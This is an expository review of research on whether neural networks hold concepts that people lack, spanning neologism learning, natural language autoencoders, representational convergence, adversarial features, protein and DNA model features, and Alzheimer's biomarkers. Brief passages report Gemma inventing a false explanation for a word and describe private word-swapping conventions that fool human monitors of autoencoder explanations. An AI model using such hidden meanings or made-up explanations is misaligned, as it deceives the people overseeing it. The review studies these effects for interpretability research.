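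They also think that words settle at a useful level of detail. People would rarely use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. They use this to argue against trying to map every circuit in a network. They point out that neuroscientists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm.

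### Training a word

A language model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Neologism learning adds one token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent, and any behavior it prompts must draw on abilities the model already had.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. To train a word for flattery, they had a stronger model answer 700 ordinary questions, three times each, with an instruction to flatter the user. They then replaced that instruction with "Give me a ~flattery answer", where ~flattery is the new token. Training made the flattering answers more likely and Gemma's usual answers less likely.

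For any answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model with the new embedding, minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β(r(flattering) − r(usual))) − log σ(β r(flattering))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The first term alone could shrink even if both answers became less likely, as long as the usual one fell faster. The second term prevents this by rewarding a rise in the flattering answer itself.

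The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant, either by requesting synonyms or by asking what such answers are like. They call the replies self-verbalizations. Gemma had seen no descriptions of the word in training, so its replies could easily be made up. To check them, the researchers put the reply into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the same behavior followed:

gap closed = (score with the prompt − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

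A result of 100% means that the prompt reproduced the training answers on that measure, and 0% means that it changed nothing. On 100 new questions, the results were:

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
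| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The new words clearly work. The long descriptions do nearly as well on average, but they are weaker evidence that Gemma can explain what it has learned, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model, wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to a 12-question survey. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that in the "like" case Gemini simply noticed how often Gemma used the word.

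A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The training answers for "wrong" contained factual errors, but the description told the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse to engage. It still closed 127% of the gap, presumably because the judge also counted nonsense as wrong.

The synonyms have a different problem. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and that word seems to have influenced the synonyms. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. The one for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Some of these odd synonyms probably reflect the starting word more than what the model learned.

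### The "lack" case

The best-known result came from an informal experiment with a new word for single-sentence answers. Asked for ten synonyms of the word, Gemma included "lack". When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap to a single sentence. The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

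Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to another but that reliably produces the same behavior in models. Gemma's explanation for choosing it, that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", was false. So a model can produce a word that works together with a made-up explanation of why it works.

It's hard to tell how unusual "lack" is without a comparison to randomly chosen words. Among Gemma's other synonyms for the same concept, "record" left the average length at 42.8 sentences, so not every odd request shortens the answer. But "text", which has no obvious connection to brevity either, cut it to 17.7. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the effect may have carried over because of similarities in their training. And a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be left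 out.

### Familiar concepts with new labels

People chose all seven concepts in the table and used an English instruction to generate the training answers for each. The instruction for short answers was "Be as concise as possible." Every concept therefore had an adequate English description before it had a new word. So did five more complex concepts, such as references to islands, that the researchers took from a public benchmark. Starting with known concepts is sensible, but it can't show that a trained word would capture something nobody knows how to describe.

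Two experiments come closer to naming a machine concept. In one, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People chose this property, but only Gemini's probabilities determine which answers have it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when prompted with five examples.

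In the other, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the model wrote an effusive one, but it refused to write one that was extremely *not* good, citing hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The average scores differed only modestly, at 3.8 against 3.2 on a scale where the model usually gave 4 out of 5. Still, the word revealed something about the model's standards that the researchers hadn't put into the training data by hand.

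Most later studies have trained words for traits that people already understand. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tie harmful behavior to a new token during training, then delete the token so that users can't trigger the behavior by typing it. The method is meant to control behavior that the researchers specify in advance.

For familiar concepts, a new word may work no better than a plain instruction. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared the two on Mistral 7B. For short answers, the trained word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. When asked to describe the word trained for children's answers, the model sometimes produced made-up terms such as "poornessily". Park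 and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new token, so they are probably not names for machine concepts.

A word can sometimes help a model more than a description does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three worked examples of a logical operation and asked them to apply it to new digits. For XOR, which outputs 1 when two digits differ, adding the name "XOR" helped much more than adding a correct explanation. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor the explanation helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably learned a procedure along with the name. *Concept Tokens* (2026) found a practical advantage to using a trained word. A full set of definitions in the prompt sometimes changed behavior more, but it often made the model neglect its other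 instructions.

None of these studies started from a feature that matches no human concept. A researcher could start from one by having a model write answers with and without the feature amplified, then training a new word on the difference between the two sets. If the word reliably reproduced the feature's effect and no description did, that would be good evidence that existing vocabulary falls short.

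### Longer descriptions in ordinary English

New words would be less necessary if longer descriptions in existing words were good enough. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured how much of a model's internal activity English text can capture. They trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the second turns the paragraphs back into a vector. The first is rewarded when the reconstructed vector is close to the original, so the text has the same role as the list of active features in an SAE.

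For three Claude models, the text preserved 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. This is good evidence that a feature without a short label might still have a longer description. The missing 20 to 40% could be noise, detail that needs more words, or content that is hard to express well in English, and the score can't distinguish these.

Even if an activation can be reconstructed well from a text explanation, the explanation may not be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalizing drift from that style. Even so, an explanation of a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue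 that such text only has to identify an activation, as a serial number identifies a machine without describing it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect private meanings. If the first copy wrote "mouse" for every rabbit and "rabbit" for every mouse, and the second copy learned to swap them back, the reconstruction would be just as good, but a human reader would misread both words every time. Denamganaï found private conventions of this general kind in one of the two systems tested. As with "lack", the words are ordinary but machines use them differently.

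The words in these descriptions seem to keep at least some of their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a text description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit references to mouse equivalents, and used the difference between the two texts to change the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of the rabbit rhyme. An edit that has a predictable effect is better evidence for a description than a reconstruction score.

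### Whether models will come to share our concepts

New words would also be less necessary if models' concepts converged with one another and with people's as the models improved. Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as neural networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text.

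One of their measures compares a vision model with a language model on captioned photographs. For each photograph, it finds the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten captions that the language model places nearest to that photograph's caption. If three of the ten match, the score for that photograph is 0.3. More capable language models tended to score higher.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect such agreement. A jar of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything relevant from its temperature, pressure and volume. Any system that has to predict things at a distance should find these summaries useful. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell proved a related result about two agents that make the same predictions. The first agent uses a quantity that can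 be worked out from either of two parts of the world separately, as a coin's bias can be estimated from either of two long runs of flips. The second uses a summary that explains everything the two parts have in common. Under these conditions, the second agent's summary must contain the first agent's quantity.

The proof covers only quantities that meet these conditions, at least approximately, and agents whose predictions agree. A network that predicts much better than people do could still use quantities that we don't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make a similar point about the convergence hypothesis. They argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but should widen again once models overtake us.

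*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), the main test of that hypothesis, found that part of the apparent convergence between models was a statistical effect. Larger models can look more alike by chance for two reasons. First, many similarity measures rise when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, even if the vectors are unrelated. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and a high match is more likely to occur by chance when there are more pairs to compare. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

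To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, repeated the whole analysis many times, and found the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards it was 0.45. For the nearest-neighbor measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models do agree more about which inputs are close to each other, but apparently not about the distances between them.

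The question isn't settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the overall trend may have disappeared because of how the correction handles the best-matching layers, so broader convergence is still possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that agreement among models doesn't establish that they have found a single underlying reality.

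Even strong convergence between models would be limited evidence about unmatched features. Rotating all of a network's activation vectors together would leave every vector's neighbors the same but change what each neuron responds to, so two models can agree perfectly on this measure without sharing any individual neurons. More importantly, these tests compare models with each other, and models could agree on a concept that people don't have.

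### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that models can learn features that match no human concept. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these wrong labels result from the classifier's use of non-robust features, and are not simply mistakes. The paper uses "feature" for any measurable pattern in an image, and calls a feature non-robust if it helps to predict the label on ordinary images but becomes unreliable when someone makes small, deliberate changes.

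Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class at random, altered the image very slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class, and relabeled it as that class. An image that still looked exactly like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat" and contain faint changes that the classifier associated with cats. Almost all the labels in the new training set would look wrong to a person.

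The researchers then trained a classifier from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained normally and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, a classifier trained on altered images got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for one trained normally.

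A stricter version labeled each class as the next one, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a frog. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get nearly everything wrong. The new classifier was still 43.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% accurate on the simplified ImageNet, so the faint changes must have contained information that also applied to new photographs.

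The experiments in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" come about as close as anyone has to showing that networks use predictive patterns that people don't. However, these patterns aren't necessarily concepts that a person could learn to recognize, and other researchers soon narrowed the claim. In a 2019 discussion in the journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh reported that some information from robust patterns had leaked into the dataset that assigned classes at random, so the stricter dataset, which assigned them by a fixed rule, is better evidence. Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are just errors by constructing ones that didn't fool other networks, and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful.

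### Errors or useful artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested a third possibility in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). He uses "artefact" to mean something that arises from the interaction between the world and the system that observes it, rather than a feature that a dictionary method invents. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, looks like no object in the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was.

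If non-robust patterns are like lens flares, it would be wasteful to discard them and risky to take them at face value. Their accuracy on new photographs doesn't settle whether they are, because a lens flare would also be a reliable clue as long as every picture came from the same kind of camera. The useful test is whether the patterns stay accurate on pictures from a different kind of camera.

Ang Li and colleagues did roughly this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), testing whether non-robust patterns that help ordinary classifiers also help networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of images. The non-robust patterns lost most of their value in these networks, while robust patterns remained useful. They concluded that non-robust patterns are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training. This favors Buckner's suggestion over the view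 that the patterns are general properties of the objects in the photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis propose that when a network stores features in overlapping directions, called superposition, many tiny changes to an image can add up through the overlaps and activate a feature whose usual pattern is absent. They found that changing the amount of superposition in small networks also changed how easily the networks were fooled. If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples in large networks too, many of the patterns that fool them reflect how the networks store features much more than what cats or dogs look like.

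Buckner's question matters most when a scientist hopes to learn something about the world from an unfamiliar feature. Finding the same feature in a second network of the same type would be weak evidence that it reflects the world, because both networks could share the same distortion. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern also helped a network trained in a different way, or predicted a measurement that involved no network.

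## Unannotated features in protein and DNA models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call each position in the chain a residue. Protein language models treat the chain as text. ESM-2, a widely used family of these models, learned by predicting amino acids hidden at about 15% of positions. DNA language models do much the same with the four letters of DNA, and neither kind of model needs labels for what a sequence does. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes one DNA model, Evo, which trained on the genomes of 2.7 million microbes.

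Biologists record what they know about proteins in databases such as Swiss-Prot, whose entries mark, for example, the residues that bind a metal or form a domain (a part of the protein that folds or works as a unit). These entries serve as the labels for known-concept matching, but they have many gaps. To establish a motif, a short pattern with a function, researchers have to find regions that share the function and align them. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) reports that ELM, the main database of such motifs in complex organisms, has only about 350. A protein feature can therefore be unmatched simply because nobody has filled in the entry.

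### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained an SAE on each of the six layers of a small ESM-2 model. Each SAE had 10,240 features for activation vectors of 320 numbers. The preprint compares these features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts (a later version appeared in *Nature Methods*). A feature matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set. The second set matters because each layer has 4.4 million possible pairs of features and concepts, so some will match by luck.

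| Units tested | Most matched units in any layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 2,548 | 143 |
| ESM-2's own neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features, ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou consider the gap between the first two rows strong evidence of superposition. The gap is smaller as a share of units, at 25% of features (2,548 of 10,240) and 14% of neurons (46 of 320). The features covered many more concepts, but there were also 32 times as many features as neurons, which gave them more chances to match one. The "neurons" here are dimensions of the residual stream, so the comparison has little bearing on the 2026 dispute over neurons in other parts of a network.

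The shuffled network produced hundreds of features for single amino acids, like the "whale" features of a random language model. But it produced none that matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, so the matches between ESM-2's features and those concepts depend on something ESM-2 learned.

Simon and Zou had to change how they measured recall, because many features are much narrower than the labels. One feature is active on just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It is never active anywhere else in the test proteins, so its precision is 1. But Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain, which is hundreds of residues long, and the feature covers only 1.1% of the labeled residues. Its F1 would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou kept precision per residue but counted recall per domain:

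recall = domains with at least one correctly marked residue / all domains

The feature marks two residues in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1. The same change would fix the beak feature's low score against the label "bird".

The F1 threshold also lets some loose matches through. A feature that touches every domain of a given type passes if just over a third of the residues it marks lie inside those domains. For example, three features matched the label for a barrel-shaped protein that bacteria use to take in nutrients. One responded only to that kind of barrel, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two, which scored 0.793 and 0.611, responded to similar barrels in general, so they seem to represent a broader concept than their label.

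### The features without a label

Fewer than 20% of features across the layers matched Swiss-Prot concepts. This is presumably an average, since the 25% above is for the best layer. Simon and Zou did not treat the unmatched features as noise.

Simon and Zou first grouped features with similar directions in the dictionary, so that they could use labeled features to infer what unlabeled neighbors might represent. One group contained features for the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate to other molecules, with each feature most active at a slightly different place. Another group had no Swiss-Prot match at all. Its features marked nearby sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars, and one was more selective for enzyme type than the others. Simon and Zou could tell from the grouping that these features were related, but they identified them by examining the proteins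 that activated them and descriptions written by a language model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each feature's description from the database entries of about 40 proteins and how strongly each protein activated the feature. It then used the description to predict the feature's peak activity in other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. The accuracy of a description was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot annotations, so many unmatched features do follow a pattern that a model can describe.

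Biologists may already know these patterns. One of the features responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that has a name but no Swiss-Prot label. The test also favors familiar patterns, because Claude could see each new protein's name, family and recorded function when it predicted the feature's peak activity in that protein. It did not have to predict which residues were active. Simon and Zou also left out features that too few proteins activated strongly, which would exclude a rare concept.

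Some features were also active on proteins that lacked the expected label, and Simon and Zou followed up three of these cases:

- **A missing motif, supported by another database.** One feature marks a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal. All but one of the proteins that strongly activate it have the Nudix label. InterPro, a separate database, lists a Nudix motif for the exception.
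- **A missing domain, also supported by another database.** A second feature marks a stretch of 80 residues in a type of protein-cutting enzyme. InterPro confirms that an unlabeled protein contains this domain.
- **Possible binding sites, not confirmed.** A third feature suggests where some bacterial glycosyltransferases bind magnesium and the molecule that carries the sugar. Simon and Zou inferred the sites from one annotated protein and say that the others need further work.

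InterPro confirms that those proteins contain the motif and the domain, but not where. The evidence for the exact positions is their resemblance to labeled examples. All three cases also involve concepts humans already had, found in places where nobody had recorded them.

Simon and Zou chose an easier case, the repeats in collagen, to test whether the model uses its features. Every third residue in these repeats is glycine. When they amplified three features for this pattern at one glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. In longer sequences, the effect continued through several repeats, weakening each time. Amplifying features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the amplified position. This is good evidence that the first three features represent the repeat and not just the amino acid, but the preprint reports no similar test for a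 feature that nobody could identify.

### More labels and more descriptions

If some features match no label because the database is incomplete, adding more labels should help match them. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) used more than 20 sources of annotation and also compared the three-dimensional structures of the regions that each feature marks. They identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape.

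Silberg and colleagues then turned to metagenomic proteins, which researchers know only from DNA collected in bulk from places such as soil or seawater. Of the 10,240 features, 615 consistently marked similar structures in unannotated metagenomic proteins. This allowed them to match at least 8,077 of the proteins to ones that biologists had already characterized. A shared structure is better evidence than a shared name, although proteins with similar shapes can do different things. The method still explains an unknown protein through a known one, so it helps less with a feature that marks nothing anyone has characterized. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations (2026)* explores labels based on the local geometry of the protein chain, which might avoid this problem.

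Longer lists of known concepts have not made most features easy to label. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures, checks a dictionary of 16,384 features against 9,276 concepts, more than 20 times as many as Simon and Zou used. Only 13.7% of the live features got a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. That 13.7% is lower than Simon and Zou's share, but the two studies used different models and matching rules, so the difference doesn't mean that the extra concepts were useless. Most of the labeled features detect a protein family or domain from a few residues in each member, as the tyrosine recombinase feature does.

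Descriptions written by language models give almost the opposite impression. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC (2026)* uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for ESMC, the research organization Biohub's successor to ESM-2. GPT-5 agents described every feature and sorted them into 14 categories. The largest are structural motifs (3,096 features), sites that bind other molecules (2,984) and domains (2,254). The 11 categories named in the paper cover 16,113 features, and the other three cover only 271.

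A system that describes every feature will also describe the incoherent and unfamiliar ones, just as the naming formula for image features always picked a word, so we can't conclude that biologists already understand 98% of what ESMC represents. The categories are also ones that biologists already use. Their sizes seem uncertain, since the paper reports 1,431 features for disordered regions, while the notes to *ESM*, a Latent Space podcast episode about the ESMC release, give about 686.

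Feature splitting also affects how well features match database labels. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* gives the example of a feature for all metal-binding sites, which a larger dictionary splits into separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. If the database has only the broad label, each narrower feature may look poorly matched even though its meaning is clear to a chemist.

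In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) use known annotations to guide the training of the dictionary, and report features that are more biologically relevant and easier to interpret. Their method is useful for finding or controlling known properties, but it pushes the dictionary toward concepts biologists already have, so it is a poor way to look for new ones.

### Looking for new motifs

Hou and colleagues also changed how the dictionary trains, but without using labels. Motifs usually involve several residues close together, so their method, MotifAE, adds a third term to the usual SAE loss:

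loss = reconstruction error + 0.4 × sparsity penalty + 0.4 × smoothness penalty

The smoothness penalty compares the features active at each residue with those active at each of the next three. The penalty is small if at least one of those three residues has similar active features. Hou and colleagues used this penalty to train a dictionary of 40,960 features on the last layer of a larger ESM-2 model.

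They then took 270 known motifs from ELM and, for each one, found the feature that best separated residues inside the motif from those outside it. The median AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. Picking the best of 40,960 features raises both scores, so the gap between them is more informative than either score alone.

One feature matched 17 different motifs, all at the C-terminus, one end of the protein chain. It was active in 96% of the 320 proteins with a known motif there but in only 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so it does not simply detect the end of the chain. It may represent something like "functional C-terminus", which is broader than any label in ELM.

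To look for new motifs, Hou and colleagues selected 6,421 features that were active in runs of 5 to 30 residues. For each feature, they aligned the runs and counted how often each amino acid occurred at five consecutive positions. Some features had a clear pattern, such as alternating leucine and proline. Only 146 features in the whole dictionary matched a known motif with an AUROC above 0.9, so at least 6,275 of the 6,421 selected features did not match any known motif that well.

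This doesn't mean that there are thousands of new, unnamed motifs. About 400 of the features responded almost entirely to one amino acid, and others responded to simple repeats. The smoothness penalty favors features that are active in runs, so the runs are weak evidence of a biological unit. The alignment also makes patterns look tidier, because it uses at most the 1,000 most active runs for each feature and discards those that don't fit. Hou and colleagues left out a control with shuffled weights because Simon and Zou had already run one, but that control was about known concepts, so it can't show how many of the new patterns would appear in a network with shuffled weights.

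Hou and colleagues leave it to future studies to link the patterns to functions, but they show that researchers can also learn about unnamed features by selecting those that predict a measurement. Earlier experiments had measured how mutations affect the stability of hundreds of protein domains. Using 412 of these domains, the researchers trained an on/off switch for each feature so that the features left on, 1,404 in all, predicted the measurements as well as possible. The median correlation with the measured effects was 0.61 on domains not used in training, compared with 0.44 for the complete dictionary across all the domains. The selected features tended to be active on residues buried inside the protein, which makes sense because a well-packed interior helps hold a protein together.

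The team also amplified these features to design more stable proteins. According to estimates from FoldX, a physics-based program, more of the resulting designs were improvements, but the team has not yet tested them in a laboratory.

### The prophage feature in Evo 2

A prophage is the DNA of a virus that has inserted itself into a bacterium's chromosome. The developers of Evo 2, the successor to Evo, reported a feature associated with prophages across many kinds of microbes, although the model was trained without labels. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for DNA models, tested how well this feature detects prophages in 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages.

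In some genomes the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others it was noisy throughout, or active in places that had nothing to do with a prophage. Lindsey and colleagues scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits cases like this one where most of the genome is not prophage:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. After the researchers smoothed the signal and removed short or weak detections, the feature averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, the best existing tool in the comparison, scored about 0.79.

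In a genome divided into 1,000 stretches, 50 of them prophage, a detector that flags 50 stretches and gets 33 right has an MCC of 0.64. If it gets 35 right, its MCC is 0.68. So a single feature did nearly as well on average as a classifier trained on labeled examples. The average is less reassuring for someone with a newly sequenced genome, who can't know in advance whether the feature will be clean or noisy there. Researchers also needed known prophages to recognize what the feature responds to, so it is a matched feature, though it might find unannotated regions.

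The noise could mean that "prophage" is not quite the right description. Bacterial genomes contain other mobile DNA, which can move between cells and often looks similar. The classifiers in the benchmark had trouble telling it apart from prophages. Across the 80 genomes, they flagged 305 regions that were missing from the published annotations. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed them all by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Another 113 had only a weak signal, 47 looked like other inserted or mobile DNA, and 31 were unlikely to be prophages.

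The feature's activity was not used to select these regions, so we can't learn from the review why the feature was noisy. An easy test would be to compare its activity with labels for all mobile DNA. If its score rose sharply, much of the noise would come from a label that is too narrow.

One strong example among the 22 likely prophages is a stretch of about 44,000 DNA letters in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*. It contains eight genes for building the virus's head and packing DNA into it, ten for the tail, and three for bursting the host cell. These genes are convincing evidence that the region came from a virus, though they were identified from the DNA sequence and not by an experiment that produced a virus.

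*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* uses a feature dictionary for Evo 2 to help separate real large-scale changes in a person's DNA from sequencing errors. It tests whether each feature is more common around real changes or false ones, which is another way to find a use for a feature before anyone has named it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* covers Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in individual cells. It argues that biology may be the best place to test interpretability methods, because databases of pathways and experiments that switch genes off provide a ground truth that language lacks. For features that match no known concept, the experiments seem more useful than the databases, because they can reveal unexpected effects that no one has recorded yet.

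### Has an unannotated feature led to a confirmed experiment?

No clear case has turned up from 2026 of researchers starting with an unannotated feature in a protein or DNA model and confirming its meaning with a new laboratory experiment. One may exist, but the published results mostly rely on databases, structures, simulations or older measurements. The Latent Space page mentions "novel features that predict unknown biology" in ESMC, but the example is only in the recording.

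The closest recent attempt is probably a study of nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are useful in medicine if they can withstand heat. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) trained ESM-2 further on the measured melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies, then built a dictionary of the resulting model's features. Features that predicted a high melting temperature marked several known causes of stability, including chemical bonds within the protein, as well as residues that nobody had identified as stabilizing. Murakami and colleagues simulated the physical effects of replacing selected residues, and the results suggested that some of their hypotheses were structurally plausible. Making the altered nanobodies and measuring their melting temperatures would be a stronger test.

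Features that already have a label have more laboratory evidence behind them than unannotated ones. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses deep mutational scans, experiments that make many mutations in a protein and measure the effect of each. The more positions at which a mutation silenced an annotated feature, the more function the protein tended to lose. The researchers hadn't used the scans to train or choose the features, so this is a fair test of whether the features track something relevant to the protein's function.

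Existing scans could also be used to test unlabeled features, and Hou and colleagues did something close to this. In 177 scans, they compared each feature's activity with how much damage mutations did at each residue. One feature, which they identify only by number, had a median correlation of 0.36 across scans that measured properties as different as stability and growth. It may track how important a residue is in general. However, the researchers acknowledge that conservation scores, which measure how little a residue varies among related proteins, match or beat the best single feature. The unnamed feature may therefore be a version of a concept biologists have used for decades.

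Conservation would also complicate a new experiment. Suppose a team mutates the residues marked by the unconfirmed glycosyltransferase feature and the enzyme stops working. That would show that the residues matter, but their conservation already suggests this, and they might only hold the enzyme in shape. To test the proposed meaning, the team would have to measure whether the mutated enzyme still folds and whether it still binds the sugar carrier. They should also mutate equally conserved residues where the feature is inactive. If only mutations at the marked residues affected binding, biologists would have learned something from the feature that conservation alone did not show.

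## Medical signals that specialists had not been using

Medical researchers can often test an unexpected signal without a new laboratory experiment, because hospitals already have records of who had a disease and how long patients lived. In two recent cases, researchers looked for what a network relied on to make its predictions and found a signal that people could measure or see themselves. Both signals were easy to describe, but specialists had made little use of them. Networks can also rely on signals unrelated to the disease, as the chest X-ray models of 2020 did.

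### Fragment length in Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Some fragments carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences that included these tags. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the model detected Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with high accuracy, but the company didn't know which signals the model was using.

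Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, describes how researchers at the two companies looked for those signals. The Alzheimer's classifier combines Pleiades's vectors for individual fragments into one vector per region of the genome, then combines those into one vector per person. Its training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

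Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades's last layer. Since a probe can't show which of these the classifier uses, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much a small change in each feature would affect the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

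Biologists already knew a lot about fragment length, which *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* calls one of the most comprehensively studied properties of cell-free DNA. The most common length is about 167 DNA letters, about 147 of which wrap around a core of proteins. Fragments from tumors tend to be shorter. Goodfire found that Pleiades represents length along a smooth curve, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts, and that the curve has an unusual shape near 167. But one part of the write-up describes the curvature there as a minimum and another describes it as a peak, so it's unclear what the shape means.

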